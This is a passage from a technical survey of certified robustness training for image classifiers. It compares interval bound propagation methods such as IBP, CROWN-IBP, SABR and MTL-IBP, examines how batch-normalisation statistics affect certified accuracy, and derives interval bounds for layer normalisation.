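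Since BN cancels the scale of the weights in earlier layers, the improvement must come from somewhere else. Part of it may come from the last measured layer, if Shi and colleagues took the widths before any BN there. The course of training probably matters too. With Adam, the first update changes each weight by about the learning rate, regardless of gradient size. A learning rate of 0.0005 is more than six times the initial standard deviation of the weights in the hidden linear layer, so one step largely overwrites them. With Xavier initialisation, the same step is about 16% of the standard deviation.

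A comparison with Kaiming initialisation also suggests that scale matters despite BN. The uniform version of Kaiming initialisation is the Xavier distribution made √3 times wider. BN removes this difference in every hidden layer at the start of training, yet verified error at 8/255 was 68.07% with Kaiming and 67.01% with Xavier. The gap must come from either the output layer, which has no BN, or a different path through training.

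### Two penalties on the hidden intervals

Initialisation only sets the starting point, so Shi and colleagues add two penalties while ε rises. The tightness penalty compares the mean width Δᵢ at each of the m hidden layers with the mean width Δ₀ at the input:

L_tightness = (1/(τm)) · Σᵢ ReLU(τ − Δ₀/Δᵢ)

The tolerance τ lies between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.5, a layer adds nothing to the penalty until its intervals are on average twice as wide as the input box. At ten times the input width, the term inside the sum is 0.4, and it cannot exceed 0.5. The penalty is therefore nearly flat for very wide intervals and does little to narrow them during training. This may be why it works better after IBP initialisation, which makes the intervals narrower at the start of training.

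The second penalty balances active and inactive neurons, using the centre c of each neuron's interval. In each layer it computes two ratios:

α = (sum of c over active neurons) / (−sum of c over inactive neurons)

β = (sum of (c − c̄)² over active neurons) / (sum of (c − c̄)² over inactive neurons)

Here c̄ is the mean centre in the layer. Both ratios equal 1 when the two groups contribute equally to the layer's mean and variance. The penalty is

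L_relu = (1/(τm)) · Σᵢ [ReLU(τ − min(αᵢ, 1/αᵢ)) + ReLU(τ − min(βᵢ, 1/βᵢ))]

Suppose a layer has one active neuron with centre 1 and nine inactive neurons with centre −1. Then α is 1/9 and β is 9, because the single active neuron lies far from the mean of −0.8. With τ = 0.5, each term in the bracket is 0.39, close to its maximum of 0.5. The penalty depends on the neurons' contributions rather than their number, so a few strongly active neurons can partly make up for many inactive ones. It applies only when a layer has at least one active and one inactive neuron.

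The training loss is the IBP loss plus λ times the sum of the two penalties, where λ = λ₀(1 − ε/ε_target), so λ falls to zero as ε reaches its target. The table shows results for CNN7 with full BN on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, trained for 160 epochs with five runs per setting.

| IBP initialisation | Tightness penalty | Balance penalty | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 53.80 ± 0.71% | 67.01 ± 0.29% |
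| Yes | No | No | 54.59 ± 0.64% | 67.63 ± 0.34% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 53.08 ± 0.26% | 66.74 ± 0.20% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 53.29 ± 0.76% | 66.46 ± 0.44% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 52.45 ± 0.34% | 66.34 ± 0.38% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 51.72 ± 0.40% | 65.58 ± 0.32% |

IBP initialisation didn't help by itself, but it lowered verified error by 0.76 points when both penalties were on. The complete method improved on plain IBP by 1.43 points. Shi and colleagues report that the initialisation helps more in deeper networks, where the growth factors multiply across more layers.

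### Raising ε gradually

The growth factors also explain why training can't start at the full radius. Without BN, the CNN7 above would need an ε of about 0.0000016 for the intervals at its hidden linear layer to average 1 unit wide. Starting at ε = 0 lets the network learn to classify first, then tighten its bounds as ε increases.

A typical schedule has a warm-up at ε = 0, a ramp and a final phase at the target radius. Kaulen and colleagues describe the now common ramp, in which ε grows exponentially for the first quarter and linearly afterwards. This keeps ε very small while the bounds are loosest.

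Earlier methods needed many epochs to raise ε. One version of CROWN-IBP took 900, out of 2,000 epochs in all, and reached a verified error of 66.62% at ε = 8/255. Shi and colleagues used one warm-up epoch, 80 epochs to raise ε and 79 at the target ε, and reached an average verified error of 65.58% in about a twentieth of the computing time. Their penalties made training only about 9% slower than plain IBP.

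The best schedule depends on the task. Kaulen and colleagues found that SABR did better with longer ramps on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but shorter ones on TinyImageNet. The training radius can also differ from the test radius. For MNIST tested at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues trained every method at 0.2.

### Narrow intervals and tight intervals

A narrow interval can still be loose, because the true range of the activation may be even narrower. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* measures looseness with propagation tightness, the radius of the smallest box that contains the true outputs divided by the radius of the IBP box. A value of 1 means IBP is exact, while a value near 0 means its bounds are far too wide.

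Tightness is easiest to compute for a box so small that no ReLU changes state within it. In the earlier network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both ReLUs are active near (0.55, 0.45), so y equals 2x₂ and a box of radius δ has a true output radius of 2δ. IBP adds the radii of the two terms and gets 4δ, for a tightness of 0.5. Near (0.45, 0.55) the second ReLU is inactive, so IBP is exact and the tightness is 1. Inactive neurons can therefore make bounds tighter as well as narrower.

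For two linear layers W₁ and W₂, the true radius depends on |W₂W₁| and the IBP radius on |W₂||W₁|. The two radii are equal for every input box only if all paths through the hidden neurons from a given input to a given output have the same sign. Under this condition, if W₂W₁ is a d × d matrix without zeros and every hidden neuron connects to every input and output, only 2d − 1 of the product's d² signs can be chosen freely.

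Random weights are far from meeting this condition. Each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of terms with random signs, so its typical size grows with the square root of the hidden width, while the corresponding IBP entry grows with the width. For normally distributed weights and 500 hidden neurons, the tightness is about 0.056. It falls exponentially with depth, so four such layers have a tightness of at most 0.003.

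The variance of the weights has no effect on this result. Scaling a layer multiplies both radii by the same number, so IBP initialisation makes intervals narrower without making them tighter. A BN layer with the same γ/σ in every channel also leaves tightness unchanged. If γ/σ varies, BN gives more weight to some paths than others, which can raise or lower the tightness.

Training on IBP bounds raises tightness. In a small network on CIFAR-10, tightness reached 0.98 as the IBP training radius grew, but adversarial training barely changed it. The sign restriction then reduces accuracy. Among IBP-trained networks with 3 to 13 layers, the share of training images that IBP could certify at 2/255 peaked at seven layers and fell with further depth.

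### CROWN-IBP: tighter bounds during training

An obvious remedy for loose bounds is to compute better ones. Linear bounds enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines, which preserves some information about how neurons depend on shared inputs. In the same small network, with both inputs in [0.4, 0.6], IBP gives a lower bound of 0.6 for y, although the true minimum is 0.8. The input d = x₁ − x₂ of the second ReLU lies in [−0.2, 0.2], where ReLU(d) is at most d/2 + 0.1. Substituting this line gives

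y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 0.1 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 0.1 ≥ 0.7

Part of x₁ cancels, which halves the error.

CROWN-IBP uses IBP for all the hidden layers and linear bounds only for the output. In the version that Shi and colleagues tested, the linear bounds have weight 1 − ε/ε_target and the IBP bounds have weight ε/ε_target, so training starts with the tighter bounds and finishes with IBP alone. With loss fusion, a training step takes about twice as long as with plain IBP.

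In tests by Mao and colleagues, CROWN-IBP certified more CIFAR-10 test images than plain IBP at 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%) but fewer at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%). Kaulen and colleagues left out loss fusion and tuned more settings, which raised CROWN-IBP to 60.94% at 2/255, well ahead of IBP, and to 34.41% at 8/255, still behind IBP. The best settings kept a substantial weight on the linear bounds to the end of the ramp at 2/255, but almost none at 8/255.

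According to work cited by Mao and colleagues, tighter bounds can lead gradient descent to worse networks because they can make the loss surface less smooth, discontinuous and more sensitive to small changes in the weights.

### SABR, MTL-IBP and TAPS

The newer methods keep IBP but shrink its influence. They all combine it with PGD, which underestimates the worst-case loss where IBP overestimates it.

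SABR propagates a small box instead of the whole one:

1. Run PGD in the full box to find a point with a high loss.
2. Choose a ratio λ between 0 and 1 and, if necessary, move the point so that a box of radius λε around it fits inside the full box.
3. Push the small box through the network with IBP and compute the cross-entropy of the worst-case logits.

With ε = 8/255 and λ = 0.7, the small box has radius 5.6/255 and its centre can lie up to 2.4/255 from the image in each coordinate. Setting λ = 1 gives plain IBP training, and λ = 0 gives adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues got their best result with a training radius of 3/255 and λ = 0.1, so the small box had a radius of only 0.3/255. In this setting SABR also multiplies the bounds after every ReLU by 0.8, which weakens IBP further.

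MTL-IBP uses the full box but gives its loss a small weight:

L = (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked point) + α · (IBP loss)

A small α has more effect than its size suggests, because the IBP loss is large when the bounds are loose. If the attack loss is 0.5 and the IBP loss is 20, α = 0.01 makes them contribute about 0.5 and 0.2 to the total. Mao and colleagues found that α = 0.01 worked best at a perturbation radius of 2/255, and α = 0.5 at 8/255.

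TAPS divides the network instead of the loss:

1. Push the full box through the first part of the network with IBP, which gives a box of activations at the dividing layer.
2. For each wrong class, run PGD inside that box to find the activations that give the class its largest lead over the true class.
3. Compute the cross-entropy from these leads.

In TAPS, the overestimate from the first part of the network and the underestimate from the second, the PGD part, partly cancel. The best split put five ReLU layers in the PGD part at 2/255 but only one at 8/255. TAPS is slow because it runs a separate search for every class. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it took about 110,000 seconds to train, compared with 12,000 for plain IBP, 24,000 for SABR and 36,000 for MTL-IBP. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box.

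None of these losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove that a training image is safe. The certificates are still valid, because a verifier computes them for the full box after training.

### IBP bounds against complete verification

Mao and colleagues certified the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with three verifiers. The table also gives the networks' accuracy under a strong attack.

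| Training method | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified, complete verification | Certified, CROWN-IBP | Certified, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 54.57% | 54.22% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.28% | 57.11% | 54.86% | 49.92% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 62.62% | 61.27% | 50.14% | 28.22% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 44.79% | 12.12% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 66.09% | 64.21% | 30.92% | 0.72% |
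| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 23.31% | 0.62% |

For the IBP-trained network, complete verification gives a certified accuracy close to the upper bound from the attack. STAPS and MTL-IBP use IBP only as a training signal, and it certifies almost nothing about the finished networks.

Complete verification still depends on that signal. IBP classed 3.42% of neurons as unstable in the MTL-IBP network, against 1.26% in the IBP-trained one, and each unstable neuron is a possible split for the verifier. Adversarial training alone does not make verification feasible, but adding a small IBP term to the loss does.

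Certifying the MTL-IBP network took about 270,000 seconds, more than seven times as long as training it. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change their CIFAR-10 comparisons. At 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time for MTL-IBP from 1,311 to 208 hours. The researchers argue that the field should aim for networks that are quick to verify rather than raise the time limit to certify a few more images.

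Anyone who needs certificates quickly, for instance for each new input as it arrives, may still prefer an IBP-trained network, because IBP alone finds nearly all the certificates for such a network.

### Tightness and accuracy at small and large radii

Whether tight bounds are worthwhile depends on ε. The table gives results from *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. IBP-R adds IBP bounds to adversarial training only as a weak penalty. Its accuracies come from earlier publications.

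| Method | Natural, 2/255 | Tightness, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported | 69.3% | 0.007 | not reported |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

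At 2/255, the certified methods with looser bounds have higher natural and certified accuracy. At 8/255, methods with looser bounds still have higher natural accuracy, but the loosest method certifies the fewest images. Mao and colleagues found the same pattern for CNN7. At small radii, certified accuracy fell consistently as tightness rose, and the best networks had a tightness near 0. At large radii the relationship was unclear, and networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy.

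Experiments with SABR help to explain the difference. Its tightness depended mostly on the radius of the small box, λε, and much less on ε. A method can therefore keep its bounds loose by propagating a small box, and at 2/255 a complete verifier can make up for the looseness. A larger test box makes more neurons unstable, and the verifier runs out of time unless training has tightened the bounds. From 2/255 to 8/255, Mao and colleagues' best λ for SABR rose from 0.1 to 0.7 and their best α for MTL-IBP rose from 0.01 to 0.5, which brings both methods much closer to plain IBP.

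### Tuned comparisons and the best current results

Every method trades natural accuracy against certified accuracy, so comparing one setting per method can mislead. Kaulen and colleagues compare each method's Pareto front, the settings that no other setting beats on one accuracy without doing worse on the other. They used an automated search to try 300 settings for each method on each benchmark, ranked them with fast incomplete verifiers, and ran complete verification on a selection from each front.

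The table gives, for each method, the setting with the higher certified accuracy of the two that they compare directly with earlier work.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: natural / certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: natural / certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: natural / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
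| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

Even after tuning, plain IBP trails MTL-IBP at 2/255 by 8.5 points in certified accuracy and more than 10 in natural accuracy. At 8/255, its certified accuracy is level with that of the newer methods. Its natural accuracy in the table is lower, but another IBP setting reached 52.59% natural accuracy with 35.09% certified accuracy. The combined front at that radius includes settings from all four methods. IBP and CROWN-IBP were strongest when natural accuracy mattered more, and SABR and MTL-IBP were strongest when certified accuracy mattered more.

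These numbers are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues followed common practice and chose settings by their accuracy on the test images. When they chose them on a held-out fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images instead, the fronts were worse at 2/255 for every method and almost always worse at 8/255. They also regard differences within 0.5 points as insignificant, and most of the gaps in certified accuracy at 8/255 are that small.

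Two 2026 methods add a teacher, a network of the same architecture that has already been adversarially trained. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, keeps the form of the MTL-IBP loss but replaces the attack loss with one that trains the new network to reproduce, on attacked images, the class probabilities the teacher gives on clean ones.

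| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: natural / certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: natural / certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: natural / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of these ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, but it leads tuned MTL-IBP by only about half a point at each radius. On TinyImageNet, tuned MTL-IBP has a certified accuracy 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's, and CC-Dist has the highest natural accuracy.

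At 8/255, a different kind of network, SortNet, does better than any of them. It certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 test images with a natural accuracy of 54.84%. Its architecture is 1-Lipschitz, so changing every input value by at most ε changes each logit by at most ε. If the true class leads by more than 2ε, no perturbation in the box can change the prediction, and a single clean pass gives the certificate without intervals. An ordinary BN layer would fit this design only if its scale were limited, because a |γ|/σ above 1 enlarges differences between inputs. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* omits this benchmark from its comparison of recent progress on the ground that Lipschitz-based methods are the undisputed leaders there.

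## Whether the choice of statistics changes certified accuracy

CTBENCH and CTRAIN normalise the IBP bounds of SABR and MTL-IBP differently, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Mao and colleagues credit CTBENCH's gains over published results partly to setting the BN statistics properly, while Kaulen and colleagues leave open whether any rule makes a decisive difference.

None of the certified-training papers discussed so far trains a network twice while changing only the source of μ and σ, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it favours Kaulen and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the choice makes no visible difference. At 2/255, it may make a difference of about a point, but the implementations differ in too many other ways to tell.

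### Where CTBENCH's gains come from

Mao and colleagues repaired the statistics, tuned many settings and used complete verification for every method. In an appendix, they argue that the effects of the repairs and the tuning can't be fully separated, because the repairs make new settings usable, such as a weight w below 1 on the robust loss. They report that such a weight can improve both natural and certified accuracy by a large margin at small radii, but only after tuning.

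The effect of changing the code can be separated from the effect of tuning in one case, plain IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Shi and colleagues published a certified accuracy of 93.1%. CTBENCH's code gives 93.18% with the same settings and 93.8% after further tuning. Of the 10,000 test images, 8 more are certified after the change of code and another 62 after the tuning.

A difference of eight images is within the noise, since the standard deviation across CTBENCH's three seeds is 0.10 points, or 10 images. Mao and colleagues also say that earlier papers reported the best of three seeds. The best of three runs is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a typical run of the older code may have certified about 93.0%. The change of code would then add perhaps 0.2 points, some of which may come from the stronger verifier.

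This case is also a poor test of the repairs, because most of them do not apply here. Plain IBP runs no attack, the best w was 1, and both implementations take the statistics from clean images. A batch of 256 MNIST images is unlikely to need splitting. Only the use of population statistics at test time certainly applies, and it should matter little at the end of training.

The tuning gain probably comes from ordinary causes such as the training radius and the L1 penalty. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues follow Shi and colleagues in training at a radius of 0.4 for this benchmark, whereas CTBENCH trains at 0.3. At this radius, CTBENCH reports a certified accuracy of 93.56% without an L1 penalty and about 93.8% with a small one. Kaulen and colleagues reached 94.00% with IBP on the same benchmark without using CTBENCH's code.

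The pattern across methods also counts against a large effect from the repairs. If mixed statistics had been lowering certified accuracy, the methods that run an attack should have gained most. The table gives CTBENCH's average certified accuracy over three seeds minus the published figure, in percentage points.

| Method | Attack in training | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
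|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | No | +0.72 | +2.47 | +0.02 | +2.00 |
| CROWN-IBP | No | +0.86 | +2.72 | −0.89 | +3.76 |
| SABR | Yes | +0.24 | +0.78 | −0.16 | +0.68 |
| TAPS | Yes | +0.28 | −0.19 | −0.21 | +0.72 |
| STAPS | Yes | +0.09 | +0.98 | +0.67 | −0.13 |
| MTL-IBP | Yes | +0.20 | +0.76 | −0.21 | +1.40 |

IBP and CROWN-IBP gained the most on every benchmark except CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where hardly any method improved. Their baselines were older and less well tuned, and part of the gain comes from the verifier. CTBENCH's main IBP network at 2/255 beats the published 52.85% by 3.14 points with complete verification, but by only 1.37 points when verified with IBP alone.

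The table is slightly unfair to CTBENCH because it compares CTBENCH's averages with best runs from other work. For IBP at 8/255, Shi and colleagues report an average verified error equivalent to 34.42% certified accuracy, but comparisons usually quote their best run, 34.97%. CTBENCH's average of 34.99% is almost equal to that best run but 0.57 points above their average.

### The CNN5 comparison

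Mao and colleagues also compare the two implementations on CNN5, a smaller, five-layer network. This comparison is their most direct evidence that the implementation matters.

| Method | CTBENCH: natural / certified | Code of De Palma, Bunel and colleagues: natural / certified | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.19% / 92.88% | 93.16% / 81.81% | 11.07 |
| SABR | 98.41% / 92.62% | 97.33% / 90.87% | 1.75 |
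| MTL-IBP | 98.41% / 92.49% | 98.39% / 91.45% | 1.04 |

They don't name the data set beside these figures, but it is almost certainly MNIST at ε = 0.3, because certified accuracy is far below 92% on CIFAR-10 and about 98% on MNIST at 0.1. They also count the images that CNN5 networks fail to certify on MNIST at 0.3. Those counts imply 92.29% for IBP, 92.07% for SABR and 92.54% for MTL-IBP, so two sets of CNN5 results in the same paper differ by up to 0.6 points, which is more than half the gap for MTL-IBP.

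According to the text, both codes used settings tuned for CNN7 in CTBENCH. This removes some of the tuning bias, but the settings were chosen to suit CTBENCH's way of normalising. The results table's heading could instead mean that each code ran with its own settings, in which case the comparison also includes differences in tuning.

The 11-point gap for IBP is hard to interpret. If the code uses clean statistics for plain IBP, as De Palma, Durand and colleagues do, the source of the statistics can't explain the gap. The natural accuracy of 93.16% is very low for MNIST, which suggests that training went wrong in some other way. But if Mao and colleagues obtained IBP by setting α = 1 in the MTL-IBP code, the bounds would have used statistics from attacked images, and the gap might be a real effect of that choice.

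The effect of choosing clean or attacked statistics should be easiest to see on this benchmark, because the limit on how far an attack can move the first layer's statistics grows in proportion to ε, and 0.3 is nearly ten times 8/255. Yet the results for MTL-IBP with CNN7 are very close. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues certified 93.62% with attacked statistics, and Kaulen and colleagues certified 93.73%. CTBENCH averaged 93.82% with clean statistics, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. When each group tunes for its own rule, the difference is 0.1 or 0.2 points, compared with one point on CNN5.

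### SABR and MTL-IBP under both rules

Several groups have trained SABR and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 with the usual CNN7, some with clean statistics and some with attacked statistics. The table gives their results with complete verification. Where a group reports several settings, the table shows whichever of the group's highlighted settings has the highest certified accuracy.

| Method and group | Statistics for the bounds | 2/255: natural / certified | 8/255: natural / certified |
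|---|---|---|---|
| SABR, Müller and colleagues | Clean | 79.24% / 62.84% | 52.38% / 35.13% |
| SABR, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues | Attacked | 79.69% / 63.33% | 51.95% / 35.01% |
| SABR, Mao and colleagues | Clean | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% |
| SABR, Kaulen and colleagues | Attacked | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues | Attacked | 80.11% / 63.24% | 53.35% / 35.44% |
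| MTL-IBP, Mao and colleagues | Clean | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | Attacked | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

The second row assumes that De Palma, Bunel and colleagues applied their usual BN rule to SABR, since they mention no exception.

At 8/255, all seven certified accuracies are within half a percentage point of each other. The choice of statistics could still have a large effect there, but only if tuning happened to cancel it in every implementation.

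At 2/255 the certified accuracies overlap, ranging from 62.84% to 64.41% with clean statistics and from 63.24% to 64.54% with attacked ones. Natural accuracy is higher in every result with attacked statistics than in any result with clean ones, the opposite of what one would expect if clean statistics helped on clean images. The more likely explanation is that the groups tuned for different goals. Mao and colleagues maximised certified accuracy and treated natural accuracy as a bonus, while De Palma, Bunel and colleagues tuned for a high sum of the two.

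### CTRAIN's reproductions

Kaulen and colleagues checked CTRAIN by retraining published configurations on CIFAR-10. They certified the retrained networks with CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds in the hidden layers as well as at the output. Some of the published figures come from complete verification or from a different network, so only four rows of the table are directly comparable.

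| ε | Method | Published: natural / certified | CTRAIN: natural / certified | Certified difference | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.35% / 53.21% | +0.36 | Yes |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 51.35% | 80.04% / 50.09% | −1.26 | Yes |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 79.66% / 46.29% | −16.55 | No: published figure uses complete verification |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 67.26% / 53.97% | 0.00 | No: different network and schedule |
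| 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 48.04% / 33.63% | −1.34 | Yes |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 34.64% | 54.34% / 32.33% | −2.31 | Yes |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.38% / 35.13% | 51.67% / 34.47% | −0.66 | No: published figure uses complete verification |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29% / 33.38% | 46.83% / 33.13% | −0.25 | No: different network and schedule |

Three of the four comparable gaps exceed the 0.5-point significance threshold that Kaulen and colleagues use, although they call the differences negligible. That description is fair for their purpose of showing that CTRAIN does not inflate results, but the differences are not negligible when comparing methods or BN rules. At 8/255, the gap for MTL-IBP is more than five times the 0.43-point range of CTBENCH's averages for IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP.

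In the four comparable rows, CTRAIN also takes its statistics from the same kind of image as the original code, clean for IBP and attacked for MTL-IBP. Two implementations that use the same source of statistics can therefore still differ by more than two points, so the gaps of 1.04 and 1.75 points on CNN5 are weak evidence about whether the source matters. The choice of incomplete verifier may explain part of the difference at 8/255. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues used both IBP and CROWN for their published figures, and found that CROWN added nothing to IBP at that radius.

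CTRAIN changed the source of the statistics only for SABR, from clean to attacked images. At 8/255 the reproduced SABR network's certified accuracy is 0.66 points lower than the published figure, but complete verification would probably close that gap, since it added 0.80 points to the published MTL-IBP network at this radius. At 2/255 the reproduced network's certified accuracy under complete verification could be anywhere between 46.29% and its accuracy under attack, 64.06%. The published 62.84% is inside that range, so we can't tell from this result whether changing the statistics affected certified accuracy.

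### Batch size and seeds

Kaulen and colleagues found that larger batches hurt certified accuracy, though they give no figures. Their batches of 512 images, rather than the usual 128, halve the sampling noise in the mean and standard deviation of a fully connected layer, but also cut the number of weight updates in 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 from about 62,600 to 15,700. This suggests that better statistics are not the main route to higher certified accuracy, either because the lost updates matter more or because the noise helps.

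Batch size may also explain part of the gaps in the reproductions. Kaulen and colleagues report using batches of 512 images in all their experiments, and a configuration tuned for 128 may need a different learning rate at 512. A comparison of CTBENCH with CTRAIN therefore reflects differences in batch size as well as in BN rules.

Changing the random seed can shift results by about as much as changing the choice of statistics. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CTBENCH's standard deviations range from 0.18 points for MTL-IBP to 0.62 for SABR. Kaulen and colleagues trained each configuration only once during their search, so chance could have put a configuration on the Pareto front or kept it off. When they retrained the selected configurations with three seeds, some were worse than others on both natural and certified accuracy. They add that training on a GPU can give noticeably different results even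 with the same seed.

With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, three seeds per rule can reliably detect only differences above about 1.1 points. Detecting a half-point difference 80% of the time at the 5% significance level takes about 16 seeds per rule.

### The nearest things to a direct test

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues come closest to testing this within certified training. In one experiment they replaced the attacked images in MTL-IBP with clean ones, so the statistics also came from clean images. At 8/255, natural accuracy rose from 53.35% to 55.62% and certified accuracy fell from 35.44% to 33.62%. But the change also replaced the adversarial loss with a clean loss, which could easily produce the same shift by itself.

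Experiments with adversarial training isolate the effect of the statistics more cleanly, but they don't certify accuracy. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) tests whether a network trained on both clean and attacked images needs separate statistics for each. Without separate layers, robustness fell to almost zero by the end of training. Sharing the statistics but giving each kind of image its own scale γ and shift β was enough for high accuracy on both. This suggests that γ and β matter more than the source of μ and σ. However, a certified network can't use this fix, because the same γ and β must apply to the whole box.

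Xie and Yuille found a larger effect from a different change. They trained only on attacked images and switched BN from batch statistics to fixed running statistics for the last ten epochs, so that the network normalised the same way in training and testing. Robustness rose by 3.0%. This supports normalising consistently, which is possible with either batch or running statistics. The result comes from ImageNet at 16/255, a very different setting from the usual certified benchmarks.

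### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would train SABR and MTL-IBP under both rules in one code base, with the same seeds, batch size of 128, verifier and time limit. Each step would start with a clean pass that sets μ and σ, and the attack would then run on the network with those values. Under the clean rule, both losses would use the same μ and σ. Under the attacked rule, another pass would recompute μ and σ from the attacked batch before the losses are computed. Because the attack uses the clean statistics in both cases, the procedures would differ only in the statistics used to compute the losses.

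The experimenters should tune each rule separately, with equal budgets and on held-out training images. They should also train each rule with the settings that suited the other, to show how much of a gap like the one on CNN5 comes from borrowed settings. Finally, they should test several values of α or λ and compare Pareto fronts, because a rule that only trades natural accuracy for certified accuracy could look like an improvement in a comparison of single networks.

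MNIST at 0.3 is a good benchmark for finding an effect, since the two sets of statistics should differ most there. CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255 would show whether the effect matters on the benchmarks that researchers care about most. Based on CTBENCH's training and certification times, one setting of MTL-IBP with 16 seeds per rule would need about a month on a single GPU at 8/255. At 2/255 it would take nearly four months with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds would reduce that to about a month if it saves as much time as Kaulen and colleagues found.

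Test-time statistics need a separate comparison, which takes much less work. For each trained network, one can recompute the population statistics from clean images, attacked images and an equal mix of the two, then certify the network again with each set. Mao and colleagues have released their trained networks, so anyone could run this comparison without training anything. Certifying the MTL-IBP network for 8/255 took them less than 16 hours.

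## Layer normalisation and other layers that normalise each input by itself

Recomputing the population statistics makes sense for BN because a trained BN layer stores μ and σ as constants, which makes it a fixed affine map. Layer normalisation stores no such constants because it computes μ and σ from each input separately, both in training and at test time. Perturbing an input therefore also changes the μ and σ that normalise it.

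Normalising each input by itself avoids several of the difficulties with BN. Training and testing use the same rule, the other images in a batch have no influence, and there is no choice to make between clean, attacked and running statistics. But σ now varies within the box at test time too, a problem that BN has only in training mode, so it also affects the certificate.

Given d numbers x₁, …, x_d from one input, layer normalisation computes

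zᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/σ,  yᵢ = γᵢzᵢ + βᵢ

where μ is the mean of the d numbers and σ is their standard deviation, again with a tiny constant under the square root. In a transformer, the type of network behind language models, the d numbers are the features of one token, which is a word or part of a word. Instance normalisation applies the same formula to one channel of one image, and group normalisation applies it to several channels of one image together. Root-mean-square normalisation skips the mean and divides each number by the square root of the average of the squares.

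Freezing μ and σ at their clean values would make the certificate invalid. For example, if the values 1, 1, 3 and 3 from the batch of four are instead four features of one input, the first output can again fall outside the interval computed with fixed statistics.

### The interval rule

Suppose every feature has radius r and the centres of the intervals have standard deviation s. A valid interval for the output follows in five steps:

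1. The mean μ lies between the mean of the lower ends and the mean of the upper ends.
2. The difference xᵢ − μ lies between lᵢ minus the largest μ and uᵢ minus the smallest μ.
3. The standard deviation σ lies between s − r (or 0, if r exceeds s) and s + r, by the same argument that limits how far an attack can move a batch's σ.
4. To get the lower end of zᵢ, divide the lower end from step 2 by the smallest σ if it is negative and by the largest σ if it is positive. For the upper end, do the opposite.
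5. Scale by γᵢ and shift by βᵢ, as for BN.

For the vector (1, 3) with radius 0.5, x₁ − μ lies in [−2, 0] and σ in [0.5, 1.5], the same ranges as for the batch of four, so the first output lies in [−4, 0].

The true normalised value of x₁ is always −1. With two numbers, μ is the midpoint and σ is half the distance between them, so the smaller number normalises to −1 and the larger to 1 (ignoring the tiny constant). Here x₁ is at most 1.5 and x₂ is at least 2.5, so x₁ is always the smaller.

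The interval is too wide because the numerator and the denominator share their inputs. An output of −4 would need x₁ to be 0.5 in the numerator but 1.5 for the largest mean and the smallest σ.

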